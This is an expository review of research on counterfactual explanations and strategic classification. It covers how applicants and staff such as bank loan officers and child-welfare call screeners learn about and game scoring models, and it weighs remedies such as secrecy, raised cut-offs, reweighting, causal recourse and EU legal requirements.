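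The company accepts anyone whose chance of being qualified is at least 50%. It therefore accepts all applicants with a degree, 55% of whom are qualified, and refuses those who have neither a degree nor any GitHub activity. It advises the people it refuses to get a degree, which is a cause feature, and they do. All of them had an independence level below 0.55, and the degree makes only those between 0.45 and 0.55 qualified, which is about 18% of them. Once they make up a fifth of the people with degrees, only about 48% of people with degrees are qualified. After refitting the model, the company refuses everyone with a degree, including those who had one from the start.

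The advice contains hidden information here because the company picked these people for their lack of GitHub activity, which revealed their low independence. The degree then erased that sign from their profiles. Removing GitHub activity from the model would solve the problem but make the model less accurate.

Improvement-focused causal recourse, which recommends an action only if it makes a good outcome likely enough, could avoid this failure. The version that uses everything known about these applicants would calculate that a degree gives them only an 18% chance of being qualified, so it would not recommend one with a target of 50%. The version that needs only the causal graph would leave out their lack of GitHub activity and estimate the chance at 55%, so it could still recommend a degree.

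König and colleagues identify two situations in which advice on causes is safe. In the first, the unobserved influences on the outcome and its effects take new random values before the person reapplies, as the weather might for the psychiatric patient. In the second, these influences stay the same, but the features are equally informative about them before and after the change, as in the software example.

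They then tested the three kinds of advice in five artificial settings and one based on college grades. Each setting had one cause feature and one effect feature, and the researchers made the effect feature easier to change. They refitted the model on data in which one third of the records came from people who had followed the advice. The table shows the change in those people's acceptance rate, in percentage points, from the original model to the refitted one. For the two causal methods, it shows results for the versions that use the full causal equations.

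| Setting | Counterfactual explanations | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused causal recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, additive noise | −94 | −93 | 0 |
| Linear, multiplicative noise | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, additive noise | −88 | −87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, multiplicative noise | −1 | −16 | 0 |
| Cubic | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College grades | −81 | −81 | 0 |

In the nonlinear setting with multiplicative noise, people who changed the effect feature were also less likely to have a good outcome than expected from their new profiles. But the difference rarely put them below the refitted model's cut-off, so a model can sometimes be refitted after gaming without refusing many of the people who did it.

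The improvement-focused method did better than the theory guarantees, since only the two linear artificial settings and the college setting meet the condition that makes advice on causes safe. However, the costs ensured that the other two methods would recommend changing the effect feature, so the table shows what happens when methods give such advice, but not how often they would give it.

The college setting is also less realistic than it sounds. The task is to predict first-year college grades, with a causal graph taken from earlier work and linear equations fitted to real student data. An admissions office would have to record the model's inputs before that year began, so none of them could be an effect of first-year grades. Nobody observed students following advice, so the fall of 81 points is best read as the result of another simulation, with more realistic numbers.

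### Designing the model and its advice together

An institution could account for the effects of its advice when it chooses the model. Avasarala and colleagues calculate which actions the institution would recommend under any given linear model, and how those actions would change people's features and outcomes through the causal graph. The institution wants the model that predicts best after everyone has acted. This model is hard to find directly because the average loss can have several local minima, so Avasarala and colleagues refit the model repeatedly and look for a stable one.

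How strongly people act depends on a number κ, and a higher κ means that change takes less effort. The researchers tried different values on an artificial loan dataset with seven features and on records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. When they refitted the model completely in each round, it settled quickly on the artificial data if κ was small, but not if κ was 5, 10 or 15. On the Taiwanese data, it settled within a few rounds at every value they tried. When they adjusted the model only slightly in each round, the changes became steadily smaller on both datasets but did not always reach the threshold for stopping.

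The mathematical guarantee, adapted from the condition of Perdomo and colleagues, covers far less than this, certifying convergence only for values of κ up to about 10⁻⁸ on both datasets. The lowest value at which refitting reportedly failed is 5, which is 500 million times higher. Avasarala and colleagues explain that the guarantee uses a worst-case estimate of how abruptly the loss can change. An institution could not use it to decide whether refitting is safe at any realistic level of response, and would have to rely on its own simulations.

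Those simulations could also be misleading. The framework recommends the same action to everyone, whatever their features, so the whole population shifts by the same amount. Avasarala and colleagues define the model without a constant term. Adding one would let the model absorb a uniform shift without changing the weights on the features, and refitting would then settle almost at once. The failures on the artificial data may therefore reflect this simplification more than the behavior of real applicants, who start with different features and react differently. The outcomes in the Taiwanese data were also predictions from another model, not the clients' actual defaults.

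The stable models had lower error than a model trained without regard to people's reactions, and their advantage grew with κ. They were also close to the best models found by random search. This supports planning for people's responses, at least for an institution that knows the causal graph.

### Drift towards leniency

Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues (2023), in *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*, simulated 50 rounds of advice and retraining. In each round, a random 5% of the cases in the refused class moved to the profiles that their counterfactual explanations described, and the model then trained on the updated data. The researchers compared five ways of generating explanations on four artificial datasets and three real ones, two about credit and one about house prices in Californian districts.

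The models got worse at classifying separate test cases that nobody had changed. Altmeyer and colleagues measured this with the F-score, which combines the share of a model's acceptances that are correct with the share of good cases it accepts. On an artificial dataset with overlapping classes, even the least damaging methods lowered the score by about 5 to 10 percentage points, and the final models classified up to nearly 25% of cases differently from the original ones. On one of the credit datasets, the score fell by more than 10 points on average.

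In Altmeyer and colleagues' illustration, the decision boundary moves towards the refused class, so the model becomes more lenient and later applicants need smaller changes. In the software example, refitting made the model stricter. The results differ because the two simulations label people who followed the advice differently. The software company measured their actual skill and found no improvement, while Altmeyer and colleagues automatically recorded everyone who reached the target as a good case, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

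Which of these is more realistic depends on the institution. A lender eventually finds out who defaulted, although this can take years. A company that trains its hiring model on past interview decisions might never find out who would have been a good engineer. It would record the padded applications it had accepted as successes, and each refit would train the model to accept more of them. The model would appear to work well because it would agree with the company's own records.

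### Who follows the advice, and who knows the graph

Most of these results assume that people follow the advice they are given. Altmeyer and colleagues and König and colleagues both assume that everyone who receives advice follows it exactly. In the framework of Avasarala and colleagues, even people with good scores act. Fokkema and colleagues allow some people to ignore the advice, and in their simulations the extra errors rise in proportion to the share who follow it.

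Real compliance is probably much lower. At the European bank that Berg and colleagues studied, most applications that failed their first trial never passed, even though the officers had good reasons to try again. Low compliance would limit the damage to the model's overall accuracy, but it would do less to protect the people who followed the advice. In the software example, a share of 16% was enough for the refitted model to reject most of them.

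Perdomo and colleagues also assume that people's reactions depend only on the model in use, so the same model always produces the same data. This is unlikely to hold for operators, who keep learning about a model as they use it. They may therefore game the same model more skilfully in its second year than in its first, and a model that seemed stable could become unstable without anyone changing it.

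Improvement-focused causal recourse and the joint design of model and advice also assume that the institution knows the causal graph. Applicants don't need to know it, because they only carry out the recommended action. Ordinary refitting doesn't reveal the graph, since it only identifies the features that best predict outcomes in the latest data.

However, people who follow the advice produce useful evidence about the graph. If hundreds of applicants raise their contributions and their skill stays the same, the company has evidence that raising contributions doesn't increase skill, which it couldn't have learned from any amount of data on past applicants. König and colleagues mention earlier work that uses people's strategic responses to identify causes in this way. But the company would need to know who followed which advice, and what their features and skill were beforehand.

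Operators can destroy this evidence. If an officer lowers the liabilities on a loan form, the record looks like that of a borrower who has paid off a debt. Even advice to change a feature that affects the outcome can then mislead the refitted model, because the theorems about such advice assume that people really carry it out. The European bank's official records left out the earlier trials, so a model refitted on those records would have learned from the altered figures, and nothing in the records would have shown which figures the officers had changed.

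## Would withholding explanations from operators prevent gaming?

The simplest remedy would be to tell operators less. Without counterfactual explanations, an officer has to find out for himself which field to change and by how much. The field experiment in Kenya supports this reasoning, since disclosing the algorithm's rule made its predictions less accurate. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) note in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* that Fair Isaac, the company behind a widely used American credit score, already keeps its exact formula secret to make gaming harder.

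However, secrecy works only if operators can't get the same information another way. It also has a drawback if they need that information to notice when the model is wrong. A child welfare agency in Pennsylvania has provided evidence on both points.

### Guessing scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to the county's hotline, a call screener gathers information, runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. The tool takes hundreds of features from public records, such as earlier reports about the family, and returns a score from 1 to 20, with higher scores meaning a higher risk that the child will later have to live away from home. If the score is 18 or above, the county expects an investigation, and a supervisor who disagrees has to go through an override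 procedure.

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. The county had published a lot about the model online but deliberately told its own workers little. The people who designed and ran the tool worried that workers who understood it would manipulate its inputs to get the score they wanted. The screen showed only a number or a message about mandatory cases. Most workers still knew very little about how the tool worked after years of using it, and one asked the interviewer to explain it.

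The workers tried to find out for themselves how the tool scored families. They read a family's history, bet on the score and then ran the tool to see who was right. They also discussed surprising scores across the office. To see how much one relative's records mattered, a worker might run the tool without that person and then again with them included. The loan officers at the European bank found the cut-off in much the same way. Four of the 13 workers wanted software to explore such changes quickly. One call screener wanted to take things out of the score and "play with it".

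The screeners' theories about the score were often right. They believed that repeated reports and younger children raised it, and both did. They also thought that every additional person raised it, which was true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but additional children lowered it. One screener told the researchers that the current allegations had no effect, then reran a case with new allegations and watched the score go up. A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs.

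Secrecy therefore left the workers with a rough and partly mistaken understanding of the model. Kawakami and colleagues doubt that it achieved its purpose and found that it made workers distrust the tool.

Probing a model differs from gaming it because running the tool twice leaves the case record unchanged. The study doesn't report anyone falsifying a record to get a particular score. The closest thing to gaming was one worker's reluctance to "go super crazy on allegations" when entering them might raise the score unfairly. That reluctance could have made the record less complete or kept out allegations that didn't belong there.

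Secrecy may have helped prevent gaming, but there are other explanations. The tool reads most of its inputs from saved records, which screeners can't change much without spoiling the documentation. The type of allegation is one of the few fields that leave room for judgement. Screeners also have less need to change the inputs, because they can recommend against the score, whereas the officers at the European bank could not overrule a rejection. Some Allegheny workers did feel pressure to comply. They knew an analytics team reviewed how often they overrode mandatory cases, and they sometimes followed a high score against their own judgement. That pressure would give them a reason to game the tool if they could. But people are unlikely to falsify records in front of researchers, and the study had no comparison group that received explanations.

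The investigators and caseworkers who take over after the hotline never see the score either (Allegheny County, 2024). This secrecy protects the outcome rather than the inputs, and the case for it is stronger. The tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home, and these workers' assessments help decide that. Seeing a high score might lead them to remove the child, which would make the prediction look correct. The drawback is that supervisors can't easily tell an overworked investigator why they passed on a doubtful case.

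### Wrong scores and the records behind them

A technical fault in the same tool showed how its users coped with errors. In the first months, some inputs reached the model incorrectly, often as zeros, so the displayed scores were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for the period up to December 2017 and compared them with the scores the workers had seen.

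Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation if the score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the others. When the correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, they investigated about as often regardless of the displayed score. They were worse at resisting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale, where they investigated 66% of all cases that the tool marked for mandatory investigation and 57% of those it had marked by mistake.

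The workers may not have noticed that anything was wrong with the tool. They had listened to the call and could read the original records, and people who judge a case from good information tend to agree more with a correct score than with a garbled one. They weren't simply ignoring the tool, since the investigation rate for cases whose correct score was in the mandatory range rose from 58% to 71% after its introduction.

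De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly measure the workers' decisions against the corrected score, which could be wrong about a child, but they also checked what investigators found. Among investigated cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the agency accepted more than half of the underestimated ones for services, compared with 15% of the others.

These workers could see all the facts of each case but almost nothing of how the model worked. This arrangement worked well, which gives some support for withholding explanations. But they had learned the job before the tool existed, and newer staff might rely on it more. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that an explanation might have exposed the fault, or might have led workers to trust the summary and stop reading the records. A counterfactual explanation could have exposed the fault quite directly. If a worker read that two earlier reports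 would have raised the score, but could see five in the file, they would know that the model had received the wrong number.

### Guessing without anything to gain

Douglas County in Colorado uses a similar tool. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. The county randomly chose which teams could see the score, and those teams looked it up after their first discussion.

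These caseworkers also guessed scores. In one exchange, someone guessed 8, learned that the score was 15, asked about the family's history and stuck with 8. They expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although the tool did not use those records. They found mid-range scores uninformative, and when a score contradicted their view, they usually looked for a flaw in the tool. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases where a score changed the decision, and no significant association between scores and decisions overall.

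The guessing is informative because gaming the tool would have been pointless. The tool calculated its score from historical records, without using the report under discussion, and the team could disregard the result. Such guessing is therefore weak evidence that operators want to manipulate a model. The transcripts come from early in the tool's use in one county, and the staff knew that researchers would study the recordings.

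Comparing these two agencies with the operators described earlier suggests what else matters besides secrecy.

| Setting | Could operators set the verdict aside? | Could they change the inputs? | How did they learn about the model? | Did researchers find gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European bank | No, not a rejection | Yes | Repeated trials | Yes |
| Foster care payments | No direct way reported | Yes | Trials and colleagues | Yes |
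| Allegheny hotline | Yes, with an override at the top | Only a few | Guessing and trials | None reported |
| Douglas County meetings | Yes | Not during the meeting | Guessing | None reported |

In all four settings, operators learned something about the model without receiving explanations. Researchers found gaming where operators needed a favourable verdict and could edit the inputs. Four cases are too few to establish a cause, and these differ in many other ways, including pay and how researchers looked for gaming. But withholding explanations would not, by itself, remove operators' need for a favourable verdict or their ability to edit the inputs.

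### When opacity helps the institution

Theorists have asked when secrecy makes a model more accurate, and they reach different answers because they assume different things about the institution. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, assume that it has already prepared for gaming. It chooses a classifier f that would work well if everyone knew it and responded, and then keeps it secret. Applicants estimate it from other people's results and respond to their estimate, f̂. The price of opacity is

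$$\mathrm{err}(f,\hat f)-\mathrm{err}(f,f)$$

where err is the error rate, the first argument is the classifier the institution uses, and the second is the one that applicants respond to. If the price is positive, the institution would make fewer mistakes by publishing its classifier.

Suppose a bank scores applicants out of 100, and those who deserve at least 50 points will repay. Anyone can add up to 10 points by gaming and will do so if they think it will get them the loan. A bank that expects gaming sets its cut-off at 60, while one that doesn't expect it uses 50. The table shows each bank's mistakes.

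| Cut-off | Applicants know the cut-off | Applicants think it is 2 points lower |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | None | It refuses good borrowers who deserve 50 to 59 points |
| 50 | It accepts bad borrowers who deserve 40 to 49 points | None |

In the top row, the applicants' estimate is off by only 2 points, but everyone who aims for 58 falls short, so the mistake affects applicants across a range of 10 points. Ghalme and colleagues call this group the enlargement set, and prove that the bank refuses its members under secrecy but would have accepted them under transparency. If applicants had thought that the cut-off was 62, only those who deserve 50 or 51 points would have lost out. In experiments with loan data, secrecy did the most harm to people with few social contacts to learn from.

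In the bottom row, secrecy protects a bank that has made no allowance for gaming. Barsotti, Koçer and Santos (2022) simulate this case in *Transparency, Detection and Imitation in Strategic Classification*. Their bank keeps its classifier fixed while applicants react. Each applicant has a real feature, such as income, and a declared one. The real feature determines repayment, but the bank sees the declared one, which is easier to fake than the real one is to improve. When the bank gives vaguer feedback, it wrongly accepts fewer people, because some applicants overestimate the cut-off and give up, and others fake too little to reach it.

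The model of Barsotti and colleagues is about applicants, but it fits operators well, because an officer who edits an income field creates the same gap between the record and the facts. It also includes an alternative to secrecy. The probability that the bank detects a fake is

$$d=(\text{declared value}-\text{real value})^{1/\phi}$$

where both values lie between 0 and 1, and a higher φ means better detection. For a gap of 0.1, the probability is 0.1% if φ is 1/3, 10% if φ is 1, and 46% if φ is 3. With effective detection, precise feedback no longer increased the number of people whom the bank wrongly accepted.

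Imitation also reduced wrong acceptances in the simulation, but this is less reassuring for operators. The simulated imitators copy the average behaviour of a random group, including people who don't try to change anything. New foster care staff, however, learned from colleagues who already knew how to get a higher payment.

Wang and colleagues consider a company that can lead applicants to improve by disclosing how it evaluates them. The company looks at education, which makes people more productive, and a second feature that only correlates with talent. If the company keeps the second feature secret, applicants can't change it because they don't know what it is. If the company reveals it, everyone acquires it very easily, and it no longer helps the company identify talent.

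In an example that fits the model's assumptions, half of 100 applicants are talented. A talented worker is worth 160 to the company and an untalented one is worth nothing, education adds 50 in either case, and the wage is 100. 80% of the talented applicants and 20% of the others have the second feature. Education costs a talented applicant 60 and anyone else 120. Under secrecy, the company hires the 50 people with the second feature, of whom 40 are talented, for a profit of 1,400. The talented applicants don't get educated, because they already have an 80% chance of the job. After disclosure, education is the only way to stand out, and it is worth the cost only for talented people. The company hires all 50 of them and makes 5,500. The applicants are worse off, since the talented ones gain 40 each after paying for their education, compared with an average of 80 before. If education cost everyone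 more than the wage, nobody would get it, and disclosure would reduce the company's profit from 1,400 to nothing.

This argument for transparency assumes that nobody can fake an education. If an operator can type a degree into the form, education becomes as easy to acquire as the second feature, and disclosure leaves the company with two useless features.

In the model of Ghalme and colleagues, secrecy matters because people's estimate f̂ differs from the actual classifier f. An operator who sees the verdict after every trial can keep trying until that difference is too small to matter. Applicants learn more slowly, for instance from last year's admissions cut-offs. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) covers such a case, in which people respond to earlier classifiers because they can't see the current one. Hiding the current classifier can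 multiply the guaranteed limit on the institution's mistakes by as much as the number of profiles from which people could move to the same new one.

Partial disclosure is also possible. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) describes a setting where regulation requires an institution to reveal some but not all information about its classifier. The institution can publish a range of possible classifiers, and it chooses the range and the real classifier together to make its decisions as accurate as possible. This is close to choosing explanations to steer behaviour.

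### What the law requires, and for whom

European Union law limits how much an institution can hide from the people it assesses. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had judged the customer's finances too weak.

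The court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. If the agency wants to protect a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

The court came close to asking for counterfactual information. It said that, for profiling of this kind, a national court could find it sufficient to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual explanation does this for one particular change. But the court did not make such explanations compulsory, or require the change to be something the person could do or something that would improve the outcome. An agency could therefore satisfy the court with an explanation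 that invites gaming.

This right applies to automated decisions. In 2023, the same court ruled that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with the help of a high-risk system, a category that includes many systems used for credit scoring and recruitment. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the institution for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but its practical effect is still uncertain because EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

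Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand what the systems can and can't do, notice malfunctions, interpret output correctly, and override or stop the systems. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to their own tendency to rely on the systems too much. These requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The postponement moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

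Neither article gives an operator a right to a counterfactual explanation of each case. A bank could probably comply with Article 14 by teaching its overseers which features the model uses, where it tends to fail and how to check its inputs, but showing them little more than a number would not be enough. Allegheny County, which is outside the EU's jurisdiction, did that with its call screeners.

Even if a bank withholds explanations from its loan officers, a refused applicant may bring the explanation she received to the branch and ask what to do. An officer who helps enough of these applicants will learn which changes work. The bank could give the explanations to an overseer who cannot edit applications, and show only the verdict to the officers who can. The officers could still find the cut-off by trial and error, so the bank would also have to limit the number of trials or have the overseer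 read the log of them.

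## Can explanations be designed to produce improvement?

An institution that explains its decisions can still try to steer people towards improvement by changing the model, choosing more carefully which explanations to give, or changing the working conditions of the people who enter the data. These remedies require different knowledge and burden different people.

| Remedy | What the institution needs to know | Main cost |
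|---|---|---|
| Raise the cut-off to allow for gaming | How much people will spend on gaming | Honest applicants have to game too, or accept a refusal |
| Reweight the features to reward useful effort | How each kind of effort changes each feature | Predictions may become less accurate |
| Choose explanations that ask for more | How hard each change is and how it affects the outcome | Applicants have to do more to qualify |
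| Give auditors and applicants different explanations | Which features are causes of the outcome | The institution has to keep the two kinds apart |
| Check the inputs or add a second reviewer | Which cases to look at | Staff time, and refusals of some good applicants |

Most of the theory is about an applicant who acts once, on her own case. The remedies often work differently for an operator, who handles many cases and may be able to edit the record.

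### Raising the cut-off

Hardt and colleagues treat classification as a game. The institution publishes a classifier, and people then change their features if acceptance is worth more to them than the change costs. An institution that knows these costs can predict the changes and choose the classifier that will be most accurate after people respond.

In their example, a school admits children based on the number of books at home. Children do well there if their homes had at least 100 books before anyone knew about the rule. Books cost $5 each, and parents will spend up to $200 to get a place, which buys 40 books. If the school sets its cut-off at 100, families with 60 to 99 books buy their way in. If it sets the cut-off at 140, those families would have to spend more than $200, so they stay out. Families with 100 to 139 books buy as many as they need, and the school admits exactly the children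 it wanted.

Those families now have to buy up to 40 books that nobody will read. In 2019, Smitha Milli and colleagues introduced a measure called the social burden, which is the average cost of getting accepted for people who deserve to be. With one family at each number of books from 100 to 199, raising the cut-off increases the burden from zero to $41 per deserving family. The children learn nothing extra, so this remedy makes the model more accurate without producing any improvement.

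Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal classifier when costs have a simple structure like this one. The classifier applies a cut-off to the cost of reaching a profile, so a feature that people can change at no cost gets no weight, however well it predicts the outcome. They prove that for general cost functions, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

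The result implies that a bank whose officers can type any number into any field can only accept everyone or refuse everyone, because every profile is equally easy to reach. Requiring supporting documents helps because it makes some entries harder to fake.

### Rewarding the right kind of effort

A scoring rule can sometimes make useful effort the best way to get a good score. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when this is possible. In their classroom example, a teacher grades a test and homework, and a student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework.

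Suppose that an hour of studying adds 2 points to both a student's test mark and homework mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework mark. Cheating and copying are the fastest ways to raise the test and homework marks respectively. But if each mark counts for half of the grade, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. Studying is the student's best choice as long as the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

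In general, effort on an activity can be induced only if no mix of other activities achieves at least as much on every feature with less total effort. Studying meets this condition because matching an hour of it would take the student 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each mark, 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying would match it, and no grading rule that rewards higher marks could make studying her best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that whenever the condition holds, a simple weighted sum of the features is enough to induce the effort.

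A counterfactual explanation can undo this balance. Suppose the test and homework count equally, and the student falls 1.5 points short of the grade she wants. 45 minutes of studying would have been enough, because studying raises both marks. But a plain search might produce an explanation that covers only the test, where she would have needed 3 more points. She can get those with an hour of cheating or an hour and a half of studying, so cheating looks quicker.

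*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, by Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025), extends the analysis to features that influence one another. It also covers cases where an institution prefers some real improvements to others. For example, a doctor may want a patient to reduce her risk of heart disease through diet instead of medication, although both work.

Suppose a health score gives diet a weight of 1 and cholesterol a weight of 2, and each unit of improvement in diet also improves cholesterol by half a unit. Improving diet by one unit then raises the score by 2, the same as improving cholesterol by one unit with medication. If the diet improvement takes the patient 3 units of effort and the medication takes 2, medication raises her score more per unit of effort. Raising the weight on diet above 2 makes diet the better choice. When effort is proportional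 to the change, as here, she puts all her effort into the feature that raises the score most per unit of effort, counting indirect effects. When each further unit of improvement takes more effort than the last, she spreads her effort across the features.

The new weights may predict heart disease less accurately than the old ones, and they can be hard to find. Efthymiou and colleagues show that if an institution wants to encourage more than one feature, the set of suitable classifiers generally has a shape that standard optimization methods can't search reliably.

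They also study people who are unsure how the model works. These people put more effort into features that they expect to matter a lot and whose effect they are more certain about. A counterfactual explanation removes much of the uncertainty about the features it names, so it would probably draw effort towards them even if others mattered just as much. Choosing which features to mention can therefore change people's behaviour even if the model stays the same.

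These results depend on the institution knowing how effort affects the features. They do not hold when an operator can edit the record, because no set of weights makes encouraging a borrower to save easier than typing a higher figure for her savings.

### Choosing which explanation to show

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, keep the idea of telling each refused person about one profile that would be accepted. The bank prepares a limited set of profiles and, from those a customer would be willing to reach, shows her the one with the highest chance of repayment rather than the nearest. Limiting the set makes it harder for outsiders to reconstruct the model by posing as different customers.

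One credit card client in their data, a student under 25, had an estimated 16% risk of default. The table shows the two explanations the methods produced for her.

| | Cut in monthly bill | Months of high spending in half a year | Estimated risk of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | – | 4 | 16% |
| Lowest-cost explanation | About $150 | 2 | 13% |
| Optimized explanation | About $400 | 1 | 11% |

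The bank can ask for the larger change because the student would still find it worthwhile. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez argue that she also benefits in the long run from the lower risk of default. But she has to do more than the old cut-off required, and the bank would have been willing to accept her after a smaller change.

They tested the method on about 1.27 million loans from the lending platform LendingClub and 30,000 credit card clients, simulating how people would respond. The optimized explanations earned the institution more than those easiest to act on or none at all. On the lending data, many people moved to profiles with better chances of repayment. On the credit card data, most did not, unless the institution also changed whom it accepted.

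The change in whom it accepts can be drastic, as a small example in the paper's appendix shows. A bank has three kinds of customer. One tenth are certain to repay, eight tenths have a 50% chance, and one tenth have a 40% chance. Each loan costs the bank 0.1 and brings in 1 if the customer repays. If the bank lends to everyone, it earns an average of 0.44 per customer. If it accepts only the safest profile and tells the other customers how to reach it, they all do, and the bank earns 0.90. If it also accepts the middle profile and offers it as an explanation, it earns only 0.50, because the largest group no longer has a reason to change.

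In this example, offering fewer explanations therefore leads more people to improve. It also means the bank refuses most of its customers at first, although it would have made money by accepting them as they were.

The method's main weakness is its assumption that anyone who reaches a new profile becomes as likely to repay as people who already had it. This is the compliant case that Fokkema and colleagues describe. If a high-scoring profile included a feature that people could fake, the method would recommend faking it and count the result as improvement. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez acknowledge this and leave it for future work. Improvement-focused causal recourse avoids the problem, but it requires the institution to know the causal graph.

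An optimized set of explanations can also leave people out. On the credit card data, the method offered none aimed at clients over 60, because it could gain more people in the younger groups. Reserving some explanations for each age group made the improvements more even.

An operator would soon see much of the set of explanations. The main lending experiment used 20. If they were equally common, a loan officer who handled thirty refusals a week would need about two and a half weeks, on average, to see them all. With the 160 explanations in the credit card experiment, he would need about thirty weeks. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez tested what happens when information leaks, and the institution kept most of its advantage. But in their test, a customer received at most one extra explanation, picked at random, which is closer to what a customer might learn from a neighbour than to what a bank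 employee would see.

### Advice that does not overpromise

An explanation can also harm the person who follows it. *Strategic Learning with Local Explanations as Feedback* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2025) calls a response harmful if it costs someone more than she gains from the more favourable prediction. Its running example is car insurance. Suppose an insurer gives a customer a simplified version of its pricing model, and this version suggests that a £200 driving course would lower her premium by £300. If the real model lowers it by only £120, she loses £80 by taking the course.

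Vo and colleagues prove that if a simplified model overstates the saving from any change that really lowers the price, there is some cost of making changes at which the model will mislead the customer. A safer option is to recommend one specific change and state the exact price that would follow. The customer can then compare the saving with her own costs and turn down a bad offer. A counterfactual explanation that includes the new score is a recommendation of this kind.

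In a simulation with 100 people, giving them approximations of the model left 49 worse off, while giving them specific recommendations left nobody worse off, even though the researchers picked the recommendations at random. In another simulation, the researchers trained the model and its recommendations together. The prediction error was less than 1% of the error with ordinary counterfactual explanations, and everyone followed the advice in both cases.

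Harmless advice may still be advice to game the model. If the customer can register her car at her parents' address for free and save £120, advice to do so passes the test, but she will have as many accidents as before. The test also leaves out what happens after the prediction, such as a default on a loan that someone should not have taken out.

When applied to an operator, the test measures harm to the wrong person. A loan officer who changes an entry spends a few seconds and earns a bonus, so the change doesn't harm him, but the borrower and the bank bear the risk.

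### One explanation for auditors and another for applicants

An explanation that exposes a fault in a model is often useless as advice. Wachter and colleagues' method exposed a dependence on race in a model of law students' grades, which advice restricted to useful changes would have hidden. König and colleagues therefore propose giving auditors full explanations and telling applicants only about useful changes. Vo and colleagues also note that most popular explanation methods report how a model behaves and do not aim to guide how people respond.

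An institution could start auditing immediately, since plain counterfactual explanations require only the model. Advice is harder to produce because someone has to establish which features cause the outcome. An institution that lacks this knowledge could give applicants a plain explanation and warn them that a feature may be correlated with the outcome without causing it, although in Tešić and Hahn's experiment a warning only partly corrected participants' mistaken beliefs about causes.

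Applicants need both kinds of explanation. Someone who wants to challenge a refusal has to know what the model used, even if it was a feature she shouldn't change. In the credit card example, the student who hears only about the $400 cut doesn't learn that a $150 cut would have changed the decision, so a true explanation misleads her about how close she was. The bank could tell her about both cuts, labeling $150 as the smallest that would have changed the decision and $400 as the one it recommends. It would then have to accept that some people will choose the smaller cut or use the explanation to game the model.

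The institution can separate the two more strictly among its staff. An auditor can examine closed or invented cases and doesn't need permission to edit live applications. She should see many explanations, because a single one gives little information about the rest of the model. An officer who advises customers needs only the recommended changes. The separation fails if the same person does both jobs, as may happen in a small branch, or if the auditor passes on what she learns.

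### When people do not respond optimally

The remedies so far assume that people know what effect a change will have and choose the best option. Real people often don't, as Ebrahimi and colleagues found in their college application experiment. An institution that plans its defenses for people who game perfectly can therefore do more harm than good.

In the school example, suppose there is one family at each number of books and only 30% of families would buy books to get a place. With the cut-off at 140, the school refuses 28 of the 40 deserving families with 100 to 139 books, because they don't buy any. With the cut-off at 100, it wrongly admits only 12 families, and no deserving family has to buy anything. The higher cut-off made no mistakes when every family was willing to buy books, but the lower one is now better for both the school and the deserving families.

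*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) compares many models of behaviour in which nobody spends more on changing her features than acceptance is worth. It proves that, under a further weak assumption, an institution that optimizes its classifier for perfectly rational people imposes at least as much social burden as one that optimizes for any of the other models. The paper also proposes a model in which each person responds to a slightly wrong idea of the classifier. Optimizing for this model leads to a less strict cut-off.

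*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who fear losses more than they value gains, judge their chances roughly and overrate small probabilities. Some give up when gaming would benefit them, so the classifier rejects good applicants to guard against gaming that never happens. Others change their features more than a rational person would and get past its safeguards. On six datasets, classifiers built for rational people were 5.5 to 8.4 percentage points less accurate when people had these biases. Under those conditions, a classifier designed for them was 9 to 13 points more accurate than the standard one.

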